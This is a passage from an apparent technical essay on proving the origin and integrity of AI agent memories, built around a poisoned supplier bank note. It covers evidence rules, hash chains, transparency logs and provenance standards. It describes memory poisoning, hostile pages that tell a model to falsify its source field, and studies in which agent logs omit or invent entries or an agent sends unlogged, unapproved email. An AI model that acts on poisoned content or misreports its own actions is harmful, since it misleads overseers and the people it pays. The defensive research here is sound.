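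A presumption of this kind would suit agent memory badly. A search returns a corrupted note in the same way as a correct one, so the person harmed by it may have no evidence of a fault. Other jurisdictions are writing rules specifically for AI. Ontario's Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text expected in November 2026 (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

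### Draft Rule 707: output that stands in for an expert

*Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) divides AI evidence into two groups. With acknowledged AI evidence, everyone knows a machine produced the item, and the dispute is whether to trust it. With unacknowledged AI evidence, one side says an apparently ordinary item is a deepfake, a fabrication made with AI and presented as genuine. Furman's committee has drafted a separate rule for each group.

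Draft Rule 707 covers acknowledged AI evidence. Rule 702 requires a human expert's methods to pass a reliability test, but it isn't clear that this test applies when a party offers a program's conclusion without an expert. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

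The committee published a first version in August 2025. It covered all "machine-generated evidence" except the output of simple scientific instruments, and many people thought this was too broad. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported the draft as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the text and held it for further study.

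The revised draft applies to a "product of artificial intelligence" that a party offers without an expert witness, if the same content would count as expert evidence coming from a person. The proponent would have to establish that the output:

- will help the judge or jury
- rests on sufficient facts or data
- comes from reliable principles and methods
- reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case

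The proponent would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, the court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The proponent would also have to give reasonable notice. The draft committee note suggests that judges look at what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output.

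Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover the supplier note, because repeating a bank account number takes no expertise. It might cover an agent's conclusion that an invoice was fraudulent. At the May meeting, Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said that software that makes an exact copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but software that uses AI to infer relationships from those contents should face more scrutiny. An agent's memory can contain both messages kept word for word and conclusions that a model drew from them, sometimes in the same store.

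### Draft Rule 901(c): suspected fabrications

Draft Rule 901(c) covers deepfakes. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence to support that finding. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. Testimony from a witness who recognises the people in a video would usually satisfy the current rule, but not the draft rule, because a good fake could fool the witness too.

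Whether courts need such a rule is disputed. In a survey of federal trial judges, 931 responded, a rate of 45 percent. Only 15 of them had encountered a deepfake challenge, but a narrow majority of the others favoured amending the rules. At the May meeting, the Department of Justice argued that the existing rules were adequate, while the federal public defender on the committee wanted to publish the draft for comment. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn has argued since 2020 that courts already have sufficient tools (Starling Lab, 2026).

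The survey could only count fakes that somebody challenged. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material that led to another person's indictment. Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The deception came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice, and the committee learned of it because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

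The committee discussed both drafts again in Boston on 15 October 2026, at a meeting that opened with a panel on deepfakes. According to Brinsa, Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the panel that she did not expect any scientific method to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people cannot tell the output of recent models from authentic media. Both work on systems for labelling AI-made content, so they know the subject well but may favour labels over detection.

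In a study whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), 1,783 adults tried to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages into authentic and AI-generated. Overall they did slightly worse than chance, and legal training did not help. If people cannot judge an item by examining it, its history becomes more important.

The September version of the draft moves in that direction. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's rules, proposed listing eight facts that could support a claim of fabrication. Brinsa points out that at most two concern what anyone can see or hear in the item. The others include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, gaps in the chain of custody, and a missing original file when a party offers something derived from it.

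An ordinary agent memory would show several of these signs without any tampering. It often has no source metadata, the page it came from is missing, and its chain of custody has a gap. The company also uses generative AI, another item on Capra's list. Even so, Rule 901(c) would not normally apply to the supplier note, because the company would openly present it as AI-written. Capra made the same point at the May meeting about images that the government concedes are AI-generated.

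Neither draft is close to taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes the rulemaking as stalled amid protests from lawyers and judges. The abstract by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier, posted on 25 November, still describes both drafts as under consideration. According to the Texas Law Review essay, Rule 707 could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

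### Borrowing these rules for agents

Someone who wants to apply the legal approach to agent memory has to defend five premises:

1. When content arrives, the surrounding system can know which channel it came through.
2. The system can keep that record unaltered.
3. The record survives when a model rewrites the content.
4. The record changes what the agent does.
5. Knowing where content came from reduces harm even when nobody knows whether it is true.

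The channel through which a text arrived seems the easiest part to establish, because the program that opens a web page has the address at that moment, much like an officer who labels an exhibit when collecting it. But the channel doesn't necessarily identify the author. "Summarize with AI" buttons, for example, put a company's words in the user's input box. *Vayner* depended on the same difference between where a page appeared and who had made it.

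Keeping the record unaltered is a familiar problem, and the established tools for it include hashes and access logs. These tools work only if whoever can edit a memory cannot also edit the record about it.

Custody is harder to show when an agent rewrites its memories. Courts have rules for copies, summaries and statements that repeat other statements, but a trial usually involves only a few such steps, and a person can often testify about each one. An agent may merge and reword the same memory many times with nobody watching. If the custody record covers only the first version and the agent retrieves the fifth, the record is of little use.

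A jury does not see an exhibit that the judge excludes, but a model still reads a memory that software has labeled "from a web page", and may or may not take the label into account. A gate could act on the label, for instance by refusing any payment to an account number that came only from the web.

The case for the fifth premise depends on how often each channel carries false content. Suppose 1 in 50 changes of bank details that reach the agent from web pages are fraudulent, but only 1 in 5,000 that come through a portal where suppliers log in. The company can benefit from treating the two channels differently without knowing which changes are false. If an employee checks every change from a web page, 49 checks will be unnecessary for each fraud. If the two rates were equal, the company would learn nothing about the risk from the label.

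Attackers can also switch to the channel the company trusts most. A criminal who steals a supplier's password can enter the false account in the portal, where the origin label is correct and the company no longer checks closely. So an origin record reduces harm only as long as the trusted channels are harder to misuse than the others.

The comparison's main weakness is the setting. A court examines a small number of exhibits, after the event, with an opponent present who is motivated to find faults in them. These conditions make the low standard of Rule 901(a) tolerable. A doubtful exhibit can go to the jury because the other side's lawyer will question the witness, point out the gap in custody and produce other evidence. Draft Rule 901(c) also depends on an opponent, since it applies only after one objects.

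An agent may read hundreds of passages in one task, and it must decide what to do before any harm has occurred. Nobody in the session has the job of arguing that a memory is false. If the agent applied only Rule 901(a), the supplier note would pass, because it really is the note that the agent saved. In the accounts department, the only person who knew the account number was false could have been the person who put it on the page. The supplier would have objected, but didn't learn of the payment until it failed to arrive.

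## Proving that a stored record has not changed

After the payment goes missing, the company exports the supplier note from the agent's memory. The supplier's lawyer asks whether anyone has changed the account number since the agent saved the note on 3 March. This question is only about integrity, and cryptography has good tools for answering it. These tools can reveal a change but can't prevent one or restore the original text, so the company also needs a protected copy.

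### From one hash to a chain

A hash stored beside the note does little to protect it from an employee who can edit both. Any other metadata stored there has the same weakness. According to *MemMark* (2026), which proposes a way to watermark agent memories, provenance data doesn't help if the attacker controls the store that holds both the memory and its claimed provenance.

A hash chain makes a quiet edit harder by including the previous hash in each new one:

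h_i = H(h_(i−1) || record_i)

Here H is the hash function, h_i is the hash for record number i, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the agent saved eight notes on 3 March and the supplier note is number 3. Then h_3 depends on notes 1 to 3, and h_8 depends on all eight. If the employee changes one digit of note 3, anyone who recomputes the chain gets an h_3 that differs from the stored one.

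But the employee could also replace h_3 to h_8, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain is consistent, so the forgery can be detected only if someone else kept the old h_8. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents and acknowledges that the system's log has this weakness. The system therefore lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite.

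Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain by editing and deleting entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The chain detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final entry because no later entry contained that entry's hash.

### Checking one record without revealing the others

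To check note 3 against h_8, the lawyer would need h_2 and the full text of notes 3 to 8, some of which may be confidential. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs:

1. Hash each note, which gives L1 to L8.
2. Hash neighbouring pairs: A = H(L1 || L2), B = H(L3 || L4), C = H(L5 || L6) and D = H(L7 || L8).
3. Hash those results in pairs: E = H(A || B) and F = H(C || D).
4. Hash the last pair to get the root: R = H(E || F).

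Suppose the lawyer already has R from a source she trusts. The company gives her note 3 and three hashes: L4, A and F. She computes L3 from the note, B from L3 and L4, E from A and B, and the root from E and F. If her result equals R, the tree contained note 3 in exactly this form. She can check this without seeing the text of any other note. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof, and for a tree of a million records the proof needs only about 20 hashes.

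Bindschaedler and colleagues build a tree for every 100 entries and chain the roots together. This caught the changes to the final entry that the chain alone had missed. Their full system added about 48 microseconds per entry and stored 512 bytes for each, so neither time nor storage is a serious obstacle.

### Who made a change, and when

A mismatched hash shows that something changed, but not who changed it. In *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vela and Pellicer (2026) treat detecting tampering and attributing it as separate levels of assurance. They acknowledge that their own forensic system provides only detection, because it uses a hash chain without signatures.

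Attribution needs digital signatures. A signer has a secret private key for signing and a public key that lets anyone check the signature. If the memory service signs every note, an employee without its private key cannot make a valid signature for an altered version, but the failed check would not reveal who altered it. To identify who made each edit, every editor would have to sign with a separate key, and even then the signature shows only which key was used. An attacker who takes over the machine that holds a key can sign anything with it.

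*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, presents signed embeddings as a way to "eliminate" the poisoning of document stores. The signature covers the embedding, the time, the author's identity and a hash of the text, and the software discards anything unsigned or modified. This would stop AgentPoison, in which the attacker writes directly to the database, unless the attacker could also obtain a signature. The supplier note would still get through, because the agent saved it and the memory service would sign it like any other note.

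A signature also doesn't prove when a record was signed, since the signer can set the clock to any time. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside service that receives a hash, adds the current time and signs both. The usual format is the internet standard RFC 3161. A timestamp from 3 March would show that the note existed by then, so the company couldn't have written it in April. It would not show that the note was new then, because anyone can submit an old document for a new timestamp. Under the EU's rules on electronic signatures, timestamps from officially qualified providers carry a legal presumption of integrity, and *Mandato* (2026) proposes relying on that presumption for agent logs.

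### What a SCITT receipt proves

The company could keep all these records on its own servers. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that even if a log is append-only, meaning it accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, outsiders must still trust whoever runs it. In a dispute with the company, the supplier has no reason to trust the company's log.

SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust, is a general design for logs that someone else can keep. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, set it out as RFC 9943, a document on the internet standards track. They wrote it for software supply chains but allow for other uses. With the supplier note, it would work like this:

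1. The memory service makes a signed statement. It contains the note or just its hash, identifies the issuer and the subject, and carries the issuer's signature.
2. The memory service sends the statement to a transparency service, which keeps the log. To be useful in this dispute, the transparency service should belong to another organisation.
3. The transparency service checks the signature and applies its registration policy, the conditions a statement must meet. For example, the policy might accept statements only from approved memory services.
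4. The transparency service adds the statement to its append-only log and returns a receipt, which is a signed inclusion proof.

The RFC's example receipt is for a log of eight entries and contains three hashes, as in the calculation above. Anyone with the transparency service's public key can check a receipt without contacting the service.

A valid receipt proves that the holder of the service's key vouched that this exact statement was in the log. If the service followed the rules, it had also checked the issuer's signature and applied the policy in force at the time. The receipt does not prove that the note is true. Birkholz and colleagues write that issuers can make false statements, deliberately or by mistake, and that registration proves only who produced them. Issuers can also register some statements and withhold others, and the log may not list statements in the order issuers signed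 them.

### Four ways to cheat

Each of the following could leave a log that passes its own checks.

| What someone does | Why the log still looks sound | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the note and rebuilds the whole chain | All the new hashes match | An older hash or root that an outsider kept |
| Cuts off the end of the log | The remaining chain is intact | An outsider's copy of a later hash, though recovering the lost entries takes a copy of the entries themselves |
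| Shows the supplier one log and an auditor another | Each version is consistent | Comparing both versions with the same published root |
| Never logs an entry | No hash ever covered it | A record of the same event that somebody else made |

Publishing roots regularly deals with much of this. When Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten competing versions of a log, neither the chain nor the tree revealed any of them. Comparing the versions with roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls, exposed all ten. The team estimates that, at assumed prices on a low-cost network, publishing a root for every 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. At one entry per second, a cheat would have up to 100 seconds to alter recent entries before the next root was published. A timestamping service or a transparency log, neither of which the team tested, could do the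 same job more simply if both sides agreed on one beforehand.

Publishing roots does not help detect entries that never reached the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm claims that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. The agent's March log has valid signatures and an intact chain, but it lists only three external emails with attachments, while the firm's mail gateway recorded four.

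Zhao's proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sent only the emails in its log. In the other, it also sent one without approval and never logged it. The log is identical in both, so no check that uses only the log can tell them apart. *Mandato* claims that an auditor can verify completeness without trusting the operator, but this can hold only for entries that reached the log. If a second record shows an email that the log lacks, a person using the agent's account could have sent it, so the mismatch is a reason to investigate but not proof that the agent sent it.

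In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the record that the coding agent aider keeps of its own work. They then made aider leave the model's reply out of the record in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. The chain still passed verification in all 28 runs. Software can also leave gaps without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, another coding agent, discarded some of the model's replies without recording them in 19 of 28 unmodified runs.

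Dai and colleagues succeeded in detecting altered records by keeping a separate log of the traffic between agent and model and comparing it with the agent's own record. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check in this way. Thirteen have nothing of the kind, and three have only an append-only log that the framework itself writes.

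In the supplier case, the company's web proxy could be the second writer for the page visit, and the bank for the transfer. A simpler precaution is also possible for memories. Birkholz and colleagues advise people not to rely on statements if they cannot find a receipt, and an agent could likewise ignore any memory without one. A note that someone slipped into the store outside the log would then have no effect. But the agent would still not notice if somebody removed a genuine note that contradicted the false one.

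### A well-preserved note can still be false

Every tool above protects a note only after the system first hashes it, so a chain also preserves any digit miscopied before then. The company could start earlier by hashing the web page as it arrives. This would help show whether the error was on the page or in the copying, but it would not detect false information on the page.

With outside copies of its hashes and entries, a company can show that a stored note is unchanged, or recover the original if it isn't. It can't use the hashes to show that an account number in the note was ever correct.

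### When the law requires deletion

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have organisations erase their personal data, with exceptions such as data needed for legal claims. If the supplier is a sole trader, the bank details are personal data, and the company could have to delete them from a log designed to prevent deletion.

Blockchains are the most extreme kind of append-only log. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published the final version of its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. It warns that blockchains have no standard process for deleting entries, and that organisations using them must still make the rights to erasure and correction effective. The law firm Slaughter and May summarises the position as "not an excuse for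 non-compliance". A log of deletions can also break the rules. *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten* (2026) describes how Belgian regulators reprimanded an organisation in 2022 for logging too much about the erasure requests it had received.

### Does destroying a key count as deletion?

The usual way to handle erasure requests is to encrypt each record and destroy its key when someone asks for erasure. The system in *aiAuthZ* clears the encrypted contents of old entries but keeps their hashes, so the chain still verifies. According to Mondaq, a legal news site, the EDPB's 2025 draft suggested destroying keys or deleting data held outside the blockchain where technical deletion was not feasible. The final version changed little. PPC Land (2026) reports that it treats hashes as personal data and warns that destroying a key protects the contents only until someone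 breaks the encryption.

A hash can reveal a short secret. If an entry contains the words "Alice's door code is" followed by five digits, there are only 100,000 possibilities, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly to find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret key, which the company can destroy along with the encryption key. Once it does, the log still shows that the agent saved something on 3 March, but nobody can use it to check whether a surviving copy of the note has changed.

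Destroying a key also fails to erase the data if someone can compute the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn about this in their own system, which generates each entry's key from a master secret. *The Sovereign AI Horizontal Memory (SAIHM) Protocol* (Jackson, 2026), an individual proposal for agent memory, presents key destruction as erasure in line with Article 17, but it derives each record's key from the owner's long-term keys and a public random number. Anyone who still has those long-term keys can recreate the deleted key. The public receipts also keep the identifiers of the record and its owner.

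Agents add a further difficulty, because a model may have copied the data into other memories. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets in long conversations and had a model write memories from them. They then deleted the original messages and simulated an attacker who had all the files and current keys. The attacker recovered 70 secrets after ordinary deletion. When each message had its own key and the researchers destroyed those keys, the attacker still recovered 67 secrets from the model's summaries and notes.

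The team's solution, Linera, computes the key for each summary from the keys of everything the model saw while writing it. Destroying the key to one message makes unreadable every summary written from it and anything written from those summaries. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets. Linera has no effect on copies that left the system before the request, or on other messages that repeat the same fact.

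It also erases a lot of harmless material. If a memory draws on f messages and users delete a random share p of all messages, the memory's chance of surviving is about (1 − p)^f. A memory based on 100 messages has about a 37% chance of surviving (0.99^100) when users delete 1% of messages. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it worked from four messages at a time. The four-message sections also produced better answers, and the system could rewrite lost memories from the remaining messages.

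Whether any of this satisfies Article 17 is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues say it depends on the jurisdiction, how long the organisation keeps its data and whether the remaining metadata can be linked to a person. The safer design keeps personal data out of the append-only log from the start and stores only keyed hashes there. Before erasing the supplier's details, the company would still have to decide whether it needs the note as evidence about the missing payment.

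## Recording where content came from

Even if a note is unaltered, the company still has to show where its account number came from. The supplier's lawyer will ask who wrote the page if the number came from a public web page, or who used the supplier's password if it came from the portal where suppliers log in. The company can establish this provenance only if the first of the five premises holds, that the surrounding system can identify which channel content came through when it arrives.

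### How provenance differs from custody

PROV is a provenance standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. It defines provenance as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in "producing, influencing, or delivering" a piece of data. Delivery overlaps with custody, but provenance records and custody records change for different reasons. If an administrator moves the memory store to another company's servers, the supplier note has a new custodian but was still made the same way. A model that rewrites the note inside the same store adds a step to its provenance without changing its custodian.

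A gap in custody leaves time for tampering, but provenance can be useful even when it is incomplete. For example, it helps to know that a claim came from a web page even if nobody knows who wrote the page.

### The supplier note as a PROV graph

PROV describes an item's history with entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a page or a note. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility, so the term covers far more than AI agents. Named relations connect them. In slightly simplified notation, the supplier case looks like this:

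| PROV statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `wasDerivedFrom(page-copy, web-page)` | The copy that the agent read came from the live page |
| `wasGeneratedBy(page-copy, fetch, 3 March 10:14)` | The fetch produced that copy at 10:14 |
| `used(write-note, page-copy)` | The copy was available when the model wrote the note |
| `wasGeneratedBy(note, write-note)` | That step produced the note |
| `wasDerivedFrom(note, page-copy)` | The note's content came from the copy |
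| `wasAssociatedWith(write-note, model)` | The model carried out the writing step |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(model, accounts-department)` | The model was working for the accounts department |
| `used(prepare-transfer, note)` | The note was available when the agent prepared the transfer |
| `wasGeneratedBy(transfer, prepare-transfer)` | That step produced the transfer |

An investigator can start at the transfer and follow the relations back to the web page, where the graph stops. PROV has a relation for attributing a page to its author, but the company doesn't know who wrote the page.

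The note's derivation from the page copy is harder to record than the other steps. Under PROV's rules, the derivation can't be inferred just because the writing step used the copy and produced the note. The model may have had forty other texts in its context window. Software can log the window's contents and the model's output, but someone still has to judge which text the note came from.

PROV is only a vocabulary and has no signatures of its own, and a graph that falsely names the supplier as the page's author is still valid PROV. The standard lets people describe who made a set of provenance statements, but that description also needs outside proof.

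### C2PA: signed claims about a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe and Microsoft, adds the signature that PROV lacks. Its format, which it markets as Content Credentials, attaches a manifest to a photograph, video or document. The manifest contains:

- statements about the file, such as which program created it, what edits followed and whether AI generated it
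- references to any earlier files that went into it
- a hash of the content
- a digital signature over all of this

A viewer checks the signature against a list of trusted certificates and recomputes the hash. The signer is usually the company that made the camera or software, so a valid manifest is that company's claim about what its product did. The photographer or writer may not have signed anything.

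C2PA began with images and video, but its specification now also covers plain text. Plain text has no place for metadata, so C2PA encodes the manifest as a run of invisible Unicode characters inside the text. These characters can survive copying and pasting, but the hash covers the whole text, so changing one visible character or quoting a single paragraph breaks the match.

Even if the supplier's website signed its pages this way, the agent's reworded note would have no valid manifest. The memory service would have to create a new one, list the page in it as an earlier item, and sign for the rewording.

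### in-toto and SLSA: signed steps

Software developers have a similar problem. The program that a customer installs looks nothing like the source code, because several tools have transformed it along the way. With in-toto, an open framework, whoever performs a step signs a record of each input and output file and its hash. The project's owner signs a plan listing the expected steps and who may perform them. If the output hash of one step doesn't match the input hash of the next, someone changed the file in between. Of the established standards here, in-toto comes closest to a chain of custody.

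SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines levels of trust for such records when an automated service builds the software. At the first build level, a record of the build exists. At the second, the service that ran the build signs the record. At the third, the service also keeps its signing key out of reach of the build steps, so a malicious script in the project cannot forge the record.

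The third level suggests that an agent's model should not write the provenance of the memories it writes. The memory service could treat each write as a build step. It would hash the full context window and the finished note, then sign both hashes with a key the model cannot use.

The plan of expected steps works less well for agents, because an agent chooses its steps as it goes. It could still cover the fixed parts, such as fetching a page, extracting its text and saving a note. A signed step also proves less when a model performed it than when a compiler did, because others can often repeat a software build and compare the results.

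### Records designed for agents

PROV-AGENT (Souza and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to cover the work of AI agents. It adds records of prompts, model responses, decisions and tool calls, so an investigator can trace a result back through the model call that produced it. In their survey of evidence tracing, Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or protection against tampering in the descriptions of PROV-AGENT and the logging systems they reviewed.

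For memories, Wang and colleagues propose recording a confidence level and an update history in addition to the source, time and transformation. They also want stores to distinguish raw observations, extracted facts, inferences and revised memories. The supplier note would be an extracted fact if it repeated what the page said, but an inference if the page gave only an account number and the model concluded the supplier had changed banks.

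The most useful addition is a field that records how each link was made. It shows whether the surrounding software logged the link as it happened, a person or model inferred it later, or the agent declared it, for example by citing a source. Declared links are the least reliable, since a model can cite a page it did not use or fail to mention a memory it relied on.

More detailed logging cannot show that the account number depended on the page. Finding that out requires running the step again without the page, or tracking how information flowed through the step. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend logging each step rather than every token, and spending the rest of the budget on the ability to replay steps.

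### What the Model Context Protocol passes along

Many agents get content through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A server offers files, searches or actions, and a client in the agent's software requests them. Because so much content passes through MCP, it would be a natural place for an origin label.

Model Context Protocol's *Resources* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, gives each resource an identifying address and allows three optional annotations: the intended audience, a priority between 0 and 1, and the time of the last change. None of them records who wrote the content or how far to trust it.

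The address can also hide the source. Under the specification, servers should use an ordinary web address only when the client could fetch the page itself. Otherwise they should prefer another kind of address, even if they download the content from the internet. An agent could therefore receive the supplier's page under an internal name, with no sign that it came from the public web.

MCP also has hints that describe tools. One of them, `openWorldHint`, indicates whether a tool deals with outside parties, and clients should assume it does unless the server states otherwise. The safest approach, according to the project's blog, is to treat anything external as potentially untrusted (Model Context Protocol, 2026). But the hint applies to the whole tool, so if a search returns an internal file and a web page, both get the same label. And because the server sets the hint, clients must not rely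 on it unless they already trust the server. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag that it can't trust.

SEP-1913, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI staff, would add labels to the returned data itself. According to its co-author's summary in *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a discussion of a related proposal, the labels would include attribution and a warning of malicious activity. Items in one set of search results could have different labels, and rules would carry sensitivity labels forward through a session. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists SEP-1913 as a draft and leaves open whether tool responses should have annotations at all. The protocol's index of proposals, which has entries up to October, does not list it as accepted or final.

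The July revision made tracing a little easier. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) says that servers should identify themselves in every result, and that the protocol now has a documented way to pass along identifiers that connect one request to the next. Developers can also add their own fields to a message. This works for a company that runs both the server and the client, but other clients will ignore fields they don't recognise.

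### Internet-Drafts on agent memory

The *SAIHM Protocol* draft points out that MCP does not define how agents should store memories. Several people have tried to define this in Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anyone can submit. Unlike SCITT, the drafts below are individual proposals with no official standing, and each expires after six months unless its authors renew or replace it. Every draft carries a standard notice that it should be cited only as "work in progress".

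Infantado and Leroux offer the fullest set of fields. Their provenance record includes:

- a reference to the source, and the source's own confidence in its claim
- the person or program responsible, and the activity that produced the memory
- references to supporting evidence
- the time of the observation and the time of recording
- the earlier version or item that this memory transforms
- an optional signature or other integrity reference

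Nobody may silently remove this record, and any change to it creates a new version of the memory. The memory service assigns the official times. Times from a client or source are untrusted until someone validates them. If the supplier's page was dated January, the store would keep that date separate from its own recorded date of 3 March.

*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) connects an agent's memories to its actions. The draft separates why an agent believed it should act, whether it had permission, and what it did. A companion draft gives every memory a source class and quarantines content that did not come from the user's own intent. In one of Rampalli's cases, which is close to the supplier's, a log accurately records that an agent made a payment but omits that the belief behind it came from a quarantined tool response.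 Rampalli also warns that a reference to provenance is not proof, so a verifier has to follow the reference and check what it finds.

Two other drafts deal with narrower problems. *Signed Memory Projection Records for Verifiable AI Context Delivery* (Ferro and Schrock, 2026) proposes signing the exact text that a memory system selected and sent to a model. It does not claim that the model received or used the text. *The Agent Record* (2026) proposes event logs that outside witnesses countersign. It argues that no deployed standard lets an outsider check an agent's stored memory without trusting the agent's operator or platform.

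### What happens to provenance in a search index

Before a RAG system can search a long page, it usually splits the text into chunks and computes an embedding for each. An embedding has no source field, so the software has to record the source alongside each chunk's embedding.

Copying the address may not be enough. Suppose the page begins with "Archived notice, no longer in force" and gives the account number 4,000 words later. If each chunk is 500 words long, the warning is in the first chunk and the number is in the ninth. A search could return only the ninth chunk, with a correct address but no sign that the notice had expired.

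The table shows what each standard or proposal records, and what happens to the information after splitting.

| Standard or proposal | Origin | Transformation | Time | Custodian | Signature | After splitting and embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W3C PROV | Source items and responsible parties | Activities and derivations | Optional | Possible to describe, not required | None | Survives if software records a derivation for each chunk |
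| C2PA | Signer and earlier files | List of edits | Optional trusted timestamp | None | Required | A chunk fails the hash check |
| in-toto with SLSA | Input files and their hashes | Signed steps | Optional | Whoever performed each step | Required by in-toto, and by SLSA from level 2 | Survives if splitting is a signed step |
| PROV-AGENT | Prompts and tool results | Model and tool calls | As in PROV | As in PROV | None reported | As in PROV |
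| Memory fields from Wang and colleagues | Source type and evidence | Operation applied | Time of writing | Author of the memory | Treated as a separate matter | No rule |
| Model Context Protocol | Address and server's name | None | Last change, as reported by the server | None | None | No rule |
| Draft by Infantado and Leroux | Source reference | Activity and parent item | Observed and recorded | Whoever made each change | Optional | Stays with the stored memory, not the embedding |

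Infantado and Leroux handle embeddings best, because they treat embeddings as a disposable index. The search uses the embedding to find a memory, then returns the memory with its provenance. Provenance belongs to each memory, so if software splits a page into chunks and saves each one as a separate memory, every chunk needs its own link to the page.

An investigator needs to know who could have altered an item, not just who is known to have done so, but none of the seven in the table has a standard field for this. Anyone with the website's password could have altered the supplier's page, for example. To trace a miscopied digit, an investigator would also need a link between particular words in the note and particular words on the page, and none of the seven requires one.

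They also lack a field for whether a source has authority on a subject. A record can correctly give the page's address without showing that the site belongs to the supplier. The company would have to add that information itself, for example by keeping a list of its suppliers' verified domains.

### Most web text has no signature

All the signed formats depend on someone at the source signing, and hardly any web pages have a signed manifest for their text. An agent would find almost nothing to read if it accepted only signed pages, and would gain little by preferring them, because a missing signature wouldn't help it distinguish honest pages from fraudulent ones.

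The encrypted connection to a website is only a partial substitute. When an agent opens a page over HTTPS, the site's certificate gives good evidence that the page came from that domain, but the agent can't pass this evidence on. After the initial handshake, both sides protect the page with shared keys, so the company could have fabricated a recording of the session. The supplier's lawyer would have to take the company's word for what the site sent, unless an independent party had taken part in the connection or saved its own copy.

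### Metadata is easy to remove

Many websites and programs delete metadata when they process a file, often just to save space. C2PA's invisible characters face another problem in agents, because attackers use the same kind of characters to hide instructions from human readers. A careful developer may strip out all such characters before the text reaches the model, which also removes the manifest.

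An attacker can also delete the label to hide where something came from. C2PA can recover an image's lost manifest by matching a watermark or fingerprint. But a short statement such as "our account number has changed" has little room for a watermark, and paraphrasing the statement could remove it.

Both objections apply to labels that travel with the content, but much less to a record that the receiving system makes and stores separately. The page's author cannot remove a field from the company's own database or write a false value into it.

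### What the system can record for itself

When the accounts agent opened the page, its software could have recorded the following without any help from the website:

- the channel, in this case a web fetch that the agent started
- the address it requested, and the address it reached after any redirects
- the time on the company's own clock
- a hash of the data it received
- a hash of the text it gave to the model, since software strips out menus and code first
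- the name and version of the tool that did the work

It should also keep a copy of the page, because opening the address again later may not show what the agent retrieved. The page may have changed, and a website can show one version to an AI agent and another to a person with a browser.

Ordinary code, not the model, has to fill in these fields. A model that has just read a hostile page could write "supplier portal" in the channel field because the page contained an instruction to do so. The code that made the connection can't be misled this way because it sets the field without interpreting the text. This doesn't ensure that the fields survive later rewriting or that models take them into account.

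The first premise therefore holds for channels that the company's own software operates, but it is weaker when someone else's software is in between. If a page arrives through an MCP server, the company can record the server and the time of the reply, but it depends on the server for the original address. The time may also be misleading, because the July specification lets servers mark a reply as suitable for shared caches, so the text could have left its source some time earlier. Similarly, when text arrives in a forwarded email, a message from another company's agent, or a paragraph that an employee pastes into the chat, the company can record who delivered it but depends on them for where it came from.

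The company can sometimes avoid the problem for ordinary web pages, because Model Context Protocol allows a client to directly fetch a resource that has a normal web address. The accounts agent could do this for any page that mentions bank details, so that its own software makes the first record.

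## What happens to source information when memories are summarised

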